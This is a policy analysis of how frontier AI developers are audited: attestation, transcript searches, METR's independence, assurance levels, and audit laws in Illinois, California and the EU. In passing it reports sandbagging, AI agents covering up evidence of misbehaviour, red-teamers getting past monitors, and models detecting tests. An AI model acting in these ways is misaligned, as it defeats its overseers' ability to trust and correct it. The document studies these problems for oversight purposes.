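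Those tests also ran without the security safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models. This is standard practice and makes sense for finding out what a model could do at its worst, but the results are much less informative about what a customer will encounter. A bank reading such a result should check which of the two the evaluator was trying to measure.

### The tested version and the one in use

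Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a developer can make a product riskier without altering the model itself, by changing its instructions, filters or tools, or the software that decides which model handles each request. An auditor can also examine the flagship product correctly and still miss a riskier version elsewhere in the company, such as an internal research model or one adapted for a single customer.

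Anthropic's risk report gives an example of a gap that outside testing could miss. The company has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. It first released models with these filters in May 2025, but the filters did not run on its contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web. That left 133 million chats unfiltered. An evaluator who tested the public product would probably have found the filters working and had no reason to ask about contractors.

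Technical attestation could close part of this gap. When a suitably equipped machine loads its software, a protected part of the processor calculates a fingerprint of that software, a short code that changes if the software changes at all. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. An outsider can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the version the evaluator tested. If they match, the outsider can tell that the machine has loaded the same software without relying on the developer's word.

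The proof covers only what went into the fingerprint. If the fingerprint included the model's weights but not its filters or instructions, the developer could change the filters or instructions without the outsider noticing. The outsider also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware. A fingerprint from one machine doesn't show what is running on the thousands of others that may be serving customers.

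Random checks would help with the last problem if each answer came with its own proof. If a developer secretly sent 1 percent of requests to an untested model, 300 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance of catching at least one. But the checks would have to cover every route into the system. Checks on customers' requests would not have revealed the missing filters, because the filters were missing only for contractors.

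Auditors also can't use attestation to determine whether a new version is safe. A developer that updates its product every week produces a new fingerprint each time, and someone has to decide which updates require new tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that audit findings should include the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions change.

For the near term, they propose that auditors compare statistical patterns in the answers of the tested and deployed models. This needs no special hardware and could expose a crude substitution, but two versions that differ only in rare situations would look the same. Fuller accounts of what a company's computers are doing, backed by cryptographic proof, are part of a level of auditing that Brundage and colleagues considered infeasible in January 2026.

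### Looking for something that hardly ever happens

An evaluator with 10 days and five tasks can't tell much about behaviour that occurs once in a million uses. By the 3/n rule, ruling out such behaviour would take millions of tests in which it never appeared. Records of what models have already done offer far more cases, and the search for the four security incidents shows how much a developer can learn from such records.

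Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. Preparing material to share with METR, an outside evaluator, helped uncover a fourth. While assembling that material in August, staff came across a set of transcripts that the scan had missed, and found the incident in them.

The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, that showed signs of an internet connection, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

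This is much better evidence than a few hundred new tests, but the size of the search matters less than the share of incidents it catches. The search found all four known incidents, which is mildly encouraging, because a search that catches only half of such incidents would find all four about 6 percent of the time. But the known incidents were probably easier to find than others, since they all came from one partner's tests and earlier searches had already found three of them. The search also looked for signs of internet access, so it could not rule out misbehaviour that leaves no such sign. And the reviewer was a Claude model, which may share blind spots with the models under review.

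Staging misbehaviour would show how much of it a monitoring system catches, just as planting flaws would show how many an auditor finds. METR's three-week exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI came close to this. Participants tried to get past the monitors and found ways to do it, but the exercises didn't measure how much a monitor misses in ordinary operation. METR has since argued that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as critical security systems, because AI agents have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

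Proving that a model never misbehaves is very hard, so an evaluator can instead ask whether the model could cause a catastrophe if it tried. Poor results on demanding tasks are fairly good evidence that it couldn't, and METR's October review relied on this kind of argument. The argument fails if a model deliberately does worse than it can, which is called sandbagging. Anthropic's risk report therefore lists the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. The argument also no longer works once models do well on those tasks.

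### Four levels of assurance

Outside experts who "assessed the model" may have spent two weeks querying it or months inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show the difference. Not all of the proposal's 48 listed authors endorse every part of it. Some of the 48 work for METR, Apollo Research or the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would all gain if developers bought more outside assessments.

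| Level | Time | Access | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a system, the model's written reasoning, some documents and key staff | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the system's internals, samples of logs, records of past incidents, interviews across departments | Expected by mid-2026, with investment |
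| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, more continuous monitoring, authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer with the contractor gap tells an auditor that its weapons filters are always on. At AAL-1, the auditor would test the filters on the version supplied, read a written assurance from the company and probably accept the claim. At AAL-2, the auditor would sample logs and interview staff in several departments, one of whom might mention the contractors. At AAL-3, the auditor could demand the records for every group of users and keep checking them for years. AAL-4 is for a company that is actively hiding the contractors' chats, so the auditor would have to account for enough of its computing hardware to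 notice machines doing undeclared work.

Brundage and colleagues say the first two levels can catch honest mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate fraud. If they are also right about what is feasible, nobody can yet sell an audit that reliably exposes a frontier developer determined to deceive. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

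METR's work doesn't fit neatly into the scheme. Its test of Opus 5.5 resembled a narrow version of AAL-1, while the October review was closer to a critical reading of one document. The team inside Anthropic has much of the access of AAL-2 and may stay long enough to resemble AAL-3. But Anthropic says only that it encourages staff to share information with the team, which is weaker than giving the team authority to examine whatever it finds worrying.

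The levels describe how hard an auditor looked, but readers may treat them as a measure of how much the auditor would find. Gujarat's pollution auditors had technical degrees and regular access to the plants, but still produced false reports. If developers adopt the levels, someone should test whether AAL-2 teams find more planted problems than AAL-1 teams.

Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover misuse, unintended behaviour, the theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction. They say these categories largely match the standards emerging from companies, lawmakers and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Under their scheme, auditors would judge the whole company, so a good result for one product would not be enough.

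### Who pays the evaluators, and who lets them in

METR did not charge Anthropic for testing Opus 5.5. In August 2026, it said it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should make it easier for METR to turn down or annoy any single developer than it is for auditors who depend on a client's fees. But METR also says that AI companies have given it access and tokens (the units in which they meter use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

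An evaluator that receives no fee can still depend on keeping an AI developer's cooperation. For METR, the R in the auditor's inequality is mostly future access to models, not future fees. An evaluator of frontier models that can't see them before release has little to offer donors, the public or prospective staff.

The critic SE Gyges thinks this and other ties disqualify METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not independent, has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any power it has. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have to step aside, while METR's staff face no such legal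 rule.

In METR's defense, it published these ties itself. Cotra would address the worry about friendly evaluators by publishing the evidence, so that outsiders can tell a tough investigation from a soft one. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially, and it has given up its veto over the embedded team's publications.

These replies address the concerns about money and censorship better than the concern about access. Readers can't use published evidence to spot a soft investigation if the developer has redacted most of it. A company that gives up its veto can still decline to renew the arrangement after an unwelcome report. METR's published criticisms are some evidence that it doesn't simply say what Anthropic wants. But in each of these reviews it ended up agreeing that the risk was low, so the reviews don't show what either side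 would do if METR thought a model too dangerous to release.

Gyges's complaint about staffing is harder to assess without knowing what the embedded team will try to check. Six people could thoroughly investigate a few claims about one company, but they could not follow every model, experiment and update there, and METR also works with other developers. Anthropic has also hired SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. More firms will bring more skills, but they also give a developer more choice about whom to invite back.

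Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between auditing firms and AI companies. They also want standard contract terms, to stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and new ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. A publicly funded body such as AISI doesn't depend on developers' fees, but without a legal right of access it would still need a developer's consent to examine an unreleased model.

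Developers have good reason to be careful about which evaluators they give access to. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for publicly available models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-level access to several rival companies would be a more valuable target, so deeper access will require better security from evaluators.

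Voluntary access also affects which companies get assessed. Four developers joined METR's pilot in early 2026, and a developer with worse practices could have declined. Like the New York employers that posted no bias audit, a developer with no outside assessment may have something to hide or may not have wanted the trouble.

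## Do the rules for AI auditors contain the safeguards that worked elsewhere?

Frontier AI developers can still choose whether to let outside auditors in. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor every year. California has passed two laws on who may audit AI, six technology companies have promised the White House that they will use outside auditors, and the European Union relies on private inspectors for some products. These rules do more to promote publication and protect whistleblowers than most factory schemes did. But the rules written so far all generally let companies choose their own auditors, whereas the core of the reform in Gujarat was to take that choice away.

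### What Illinois will require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the law made Illinois the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on large AI developers, and the first to require independent audits. It takes effect in January 2027, but the audit duty starts a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

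The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These thresholds leave less room for argument than New York City's hiring law, under which each employer decides whether its software is covered. But a company that learns to train an equally capable model with fewer operations can fall outside the Illinois law.

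A developer must first publish a framework describing how it identifies and limits catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime by the model, or a model escaping control. The auditor then checks whether the developer followed its framework and met the Act's publication rules, so a bank can't use the result to judge whether a hiring program is biased.

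Suppose a developer's framework promises that a separate team will review every weapons test before a model's release. The auditor can ask for the records and may find that one model was released without a review, but doesn't have to judge whether the tests were any good. A developer can set itself a low threshold, meet it and receive a favourable report, much as a vendor certified to ISO/IEC 42001 decides how much risk it will accept. The Act does require a detailed assessment of internal controls, which gives a determined auditor some room to criticise.

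The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which can't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, though the Act doesn't specify whether a separate consulting contract counts as a financial interest. TÜV SÜD was negotiating such a contract when it declared the Brumadinho dam stable. The auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may require auditors to read these materials on its premises and forbid them from taking notes or making copies. The Act does not expressly entitle the auditor to test a model.

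Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, explaining the redactions as far as secrecy allows. It must also send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. If either asks for access to the report, the developer may still redact it. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public-records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to see some, but the audit clause gives officials no right to an unredacted report. Brazil's mining authority had a similar problem when it received the declaration about the dam but not the measurements.

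Lawmakers negotiated some of these terms. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of company information addressed concerns from Anthropic, state officials and others. Lawmakers also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and barred private citizens from suing under the Act. Anthropic had an interest as a developer, but a company can reasonably want to keep its security arrangements out of a public report.

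### California regulates the auditors

Governor Gavin Newsom signed both California laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that the state recognises as competent to assess AI risks. By January 2028, a state agency must write the criteria for recognising IVOs and the procedures for suspending them, according to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Developers don't have to hire an IVO. An IVO may charge the company it assesses market rates if the fee doesn't depend on the result.

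The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors. From January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law. A SOC 2 report or a voluntary certificate about something other than state law would probably fall outside this rule, so the registry would not have covered the audits in the Delve case.

The law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has several useful rules for the audits it does cover. Auditors can't evaluate systems they designed themselves, which rules out the conflict of interest that arises when a factory auditor offers to fix a problem and then returns to inspect the repair. They must tell the client what they didn't examine and where they lacked evidence or access. They must also keep the documents behind their results for at least 10 years, which would help anyone who later investigates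 a false pass. But the report goes only to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

The rules on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit became weaker during drafting. An earlier version of the law barred auditors from working for an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version only bars them from seeking or negotiating a job with the company while they take part in the audit, so they could start talks as soon as their work on it ends. It still keeps people who recently worked on the system at the company off the audit team.

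A registered auditor must show its registration number in its advertising. The state must say on its website that registration isn't an endorsement, but a buyer who sees an official number in a brochure may never visit the website.

### Promises, studies and European inspectors

Virginia has only commissioned a study. Under HB 797, a legislative commission will recommend how to license IVOs, and lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

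Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for each developer to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that makes sure the company fixes problems. The external auditor should assess whether the controls work, which is more ambitious than checking whether a developer followed its own framework. But the accord is voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves.

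Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence means. One developer could have a team work inside the company for months while another bought a short review from a friendly consultant, and both could say they had kept the promise. The signatories plan to meet regularly to agree on standards, so they may define these terms later. Trump also plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

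Illinois will let a developer comply with a federal rule instead of the state's Act, but only if the federal rule requires audits at least as strict as the Act's. The accord doesn't qualify, because it doesn't require anything.

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024 and applies in stages, lets vendors of most high-risk systems assess themselves. These systems include hiring software, so a European bank could receive a declaration that only the vendor has checked. Some biometric systems need a notified body, and AI in products such as medical devices may need one under existing product law. In the procedure for biometric systems, the vendor normally chooses the notified body, as PIP did for its breast implants. But the notified body has to run its own tests if the vendor's test results don't satisfy it.

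The EU also has a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign generally commit to using independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff.

The British government has so far preferred to build up the profession before regulating it. Its 2025 roadmap for AI assurance proposes a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need. Evaluators have also written rules for themselves. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from a group that includes METR, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency.

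### The safeguards side by side

In the first two columns of this table, "present" would mean that someone other than the audited company chooses or pays the auditor.

| Scheme | Choice of auditor | Payment | Back-checks | Access | Publication | Duty to fix | Penalty for a false pass | Protected channel for insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Absent | Partial: developer pays, but not by result | Absent | Partial: necessary materials, no express right to test | Partial: redacted report | Partial: fines for breaking its own framework | Absent | Present: developer's safety staff |
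| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Absent | Partial: client may pay, but not by result for IVOs | Undecided | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partial: loss of recognition or registration | Partial: auditor's staff |
| Virginia HB 797 | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| White House accord | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Partial: board committee follows up | Absent | Undecided |
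| EU AI Act, biometric systems that need a notified body | Absent, with exceptions such as police systems | Absent | Partial: authorities can check products on sale | Present | Partial: certificate details | Present: notified body can withdraw the certificate | Partial: fines for neglecting its duties | Present: EU whistleblower law |

Who chooses the auditor matters most. Illinois and California both bar a developer from paying more for a good result, but neither stops it from switching auditors the next year. Suppose a firm earns $2 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the work for five years, so it has $10 million in future fees at stake. If a dishonest audit has a 5 percent chance of being exposed, the firm gains financially from honesty only if exposure would cost it more than $200 million, and few specialist AI auditors have that much to lose.

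If back-checks raised the chance of exposure to 50 percent, a possible loss of $20 million would be enough. Illinois has no back-checks, but publishing the report may raise the chance of exposure a little, because a developer's employees can compare it with what they know. California could still add back-checks when it writes its procedures for suspending IVOs.

The third weak point is that the Illinois Act contains no fine for an auditor who overlooks or conceals a violation. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company at the law's revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue. These fines may add to the pressure on auditors, because an auditor who reports that a developer broke its own framework gives the attorney general evidence against a client.

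California can remove an auditor from its registry and refer the case to the attorney general, after giving the auditor a chance to correct the problem. It treats licensed accountants differently. If they follow their profession's standards, the law assumes that they meet its requirements on independence and audit reports, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Accounting firms have a good deal at stake, because a firm that loses its licence loses all its audit work. Even so, the different treatment could look like a favour to a powerful profession, and Delve's customers also received reports from auditors that Delve described as licensed.

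The rules for insiders also leave a gap. Illinois protects a developer's safety staff if they report a serious danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. The developer must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem. But the Act doesn't list the auditor among those to whom staff can make a protected report, so an employee who knows that the auditor is reading incomplete records would be safer calling the attorney general's hotline than telling the auditor.

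### Legal protection in return for a certificate

The first version of SB 813 gave developers more legal protection. It would have had the attorney general approve private certifiers for three years at a time. If a certified AI system later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that this clause was in the bill's early versions and was later removed.

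Offering the presumption to certified developers gives them a reason to accept inspections that no law requires. Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance each year of a lawsuit over an accident that caused $500 million in damage. If injured people would win half of such cases without the presumption and a fifth with it, the certificate cuts the developer's expected cost from $5 million a year to $2 million. A careful certifier could require the developer to spend some of that $3 million saving on safety before certifying it.

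A lenient certifier could sell the same $3 million benefit and ask for much less work. If it wrongly certified a developer, an injured person would have to overcome the presumption, even though the evidence might be on the developer's computers. The owners of Ali Enterprises used their SA8000 certificate in much this way after the fire, and a legal presumption would have strengthened their argument. Legal protection therefore makes most sense after a state has shown that its certifiers catch serious problems, which nobody has yet measured for AI.

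In the final law, an audit to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can show the jury a favourable report, and the injured person can point out what the auditor failed to examine. The Senate approved this version by 37 votes to none. Lawmakers had also dropped a proposed state commission and a second, more demanding set of standards, both described in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of an earlier draft. The second set would have let buyers distinguish developers that exceeded the legal minimum from those that barely met it.

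### Who wants which rules

Auditing firms have themselves asked for rules on auditors. Desai wants the accord's signatories to set minimum qualifications for assessors and adopt her other criteria for a credible assessment. The auditing firm BABL AI was an early supporter of AB 1405 (Werner 2025, *BABL AI Supports California’s Groundbreaking AI Auditor Enrollment Bill*). Established firms profit from such rules, which bring in customers and keep out cheap competitors. The public could also gain, because those competitors may include the firms that sign reports in bulk. But firms that want to be credible should also welcome back-checks, which are a harder test than a list of qualifications.

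Supporters of IVOs want private specialists to do work they think the state can't do quickly enough. Fathom, which promotes the idea, was the bill's official source, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The Transparency Coalition, which testified for the California bills, compares AI auditors to the accountants who check large companies' books, and notes that the Enron scandal destroyed Arthur Andersen. A scandal is much less of a threat to AI auditors, because they have few clients to lose.

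A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce, which speaks for companies that may have to pay for audits, called an earlier draft of AB 1405 "premature", according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. She argued that without objective standards a registry would produce audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust". The final law partly supports her point, since it requires auditors to follow widely recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". If none exist, a registered auditor can use its own methods, and buyers may trust its report more than they should.

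The Center for Democracy and Technology raises a related concern in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). It accepts that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that it is still very hard to build tests that measure what assessors want to know. If so, a law that shields audited companies would reward them for passing tests of unknown value. The centre campaigns on digital rights, so it may weigh harm to the public more heavily than the cost of audits, but its warning is supported by the trouble evaluators have had with models that can detect when they are being tested.

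The Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, says in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry, since there are only about five frontier developers. It is commenting on a proposed framework that assumes such an industry will carry out assessments beyond those done by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI would examine models before release but could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute also stresses liability for severe harm, without blanket legal protection for companies.

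The case for government assessors is strong for frontier models, because a state can more easily staff a team to assess five companies than thousands of hiring programs. Government assessors don't need a developer to rehire them, which removes most of R. But public employment doesn't guarantee careful work. New York City's enforcement department missed most of the potential problems that the state's comptroller found in the same bias audits. A government may also have reasons to be lenient with a company whose models its agencies use.

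### Too few auditors for a lottery?

Gujarat could assign auditors at random because it had many plants and many audit firms. Frontier AI has few developers and perhaps even fewer firms that can audit them well. Illinois requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier safety, so a firm can hire such experts for the job. This lets more firms qualify, but several may hire the same few experts, some of whom have worked for the developers.

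Conflicts of interest shrink the pool further. Suppose four firms are good enough, and each has a 50 percent chance of a tie to a particular developer that should disqualify it. The chance that no more than one firm remains, which would make random assignment impossible, is 31 percent. With eight firms, it falls below 4 percent. Random assignment could therefore become practical with a modest number of new firms, provided they don't all have the same ties.

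Rules can make the shortage of auditors worse. California officials estimated in 2025 that running an earlier version of the AB 1405 scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *AB 1405*, 2025). If registration fees had to cover that cost and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. KPMG could afford this, but a university group or a three-person firm might decide not to register. The state could charge small auditors less or pay part of the cost.

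Under the EU's code, a developer that searches early for a qualified outside evaluator and finds none can go ahead without one, though it should allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception prevents a shortage of evaluators from stopping every release, but a developer might qualify for it by offering terms too poor for any evaluator to accept.

A state could start with a smaller lottery. It could approve a pool of firms after checking their skills and security, let each developer object to a firm for a stated reason, and draw from the rest. If too few firms remained, it could draw individual experts and form a team for each audit. Developers have legitimate worries about security because an auditor who moves between rivals carries valuable knowledge. A state should settle those worries before a firm enters the pool, because a developer that could object after every draw could in effect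 choose its own auditor.

The way auditors are paid may be easier to change. Illinois will charge each large developer a share of the cost of administering the Act. If the Act were amended, the state could collect audit fees the same way and pay the auditors itself.

Back-checks can also work with few auditors, but they would have to be more frequent than in Gujarat. A team there audited many plants, so it was almost certain to face at least one back-check. A firm with a single AI client and the same odds would usually face none in a given year. The state could instead repeat part of every audit. Suppose an auditor reports on 50 checks and has invented the results of 10. A second team that repeats 10 of the 50 at random has about a 92 percent chance of including at least one with an invented result. The second team could come from a university or a government institute, so the state wouldn't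 need another firm from the same small pool.
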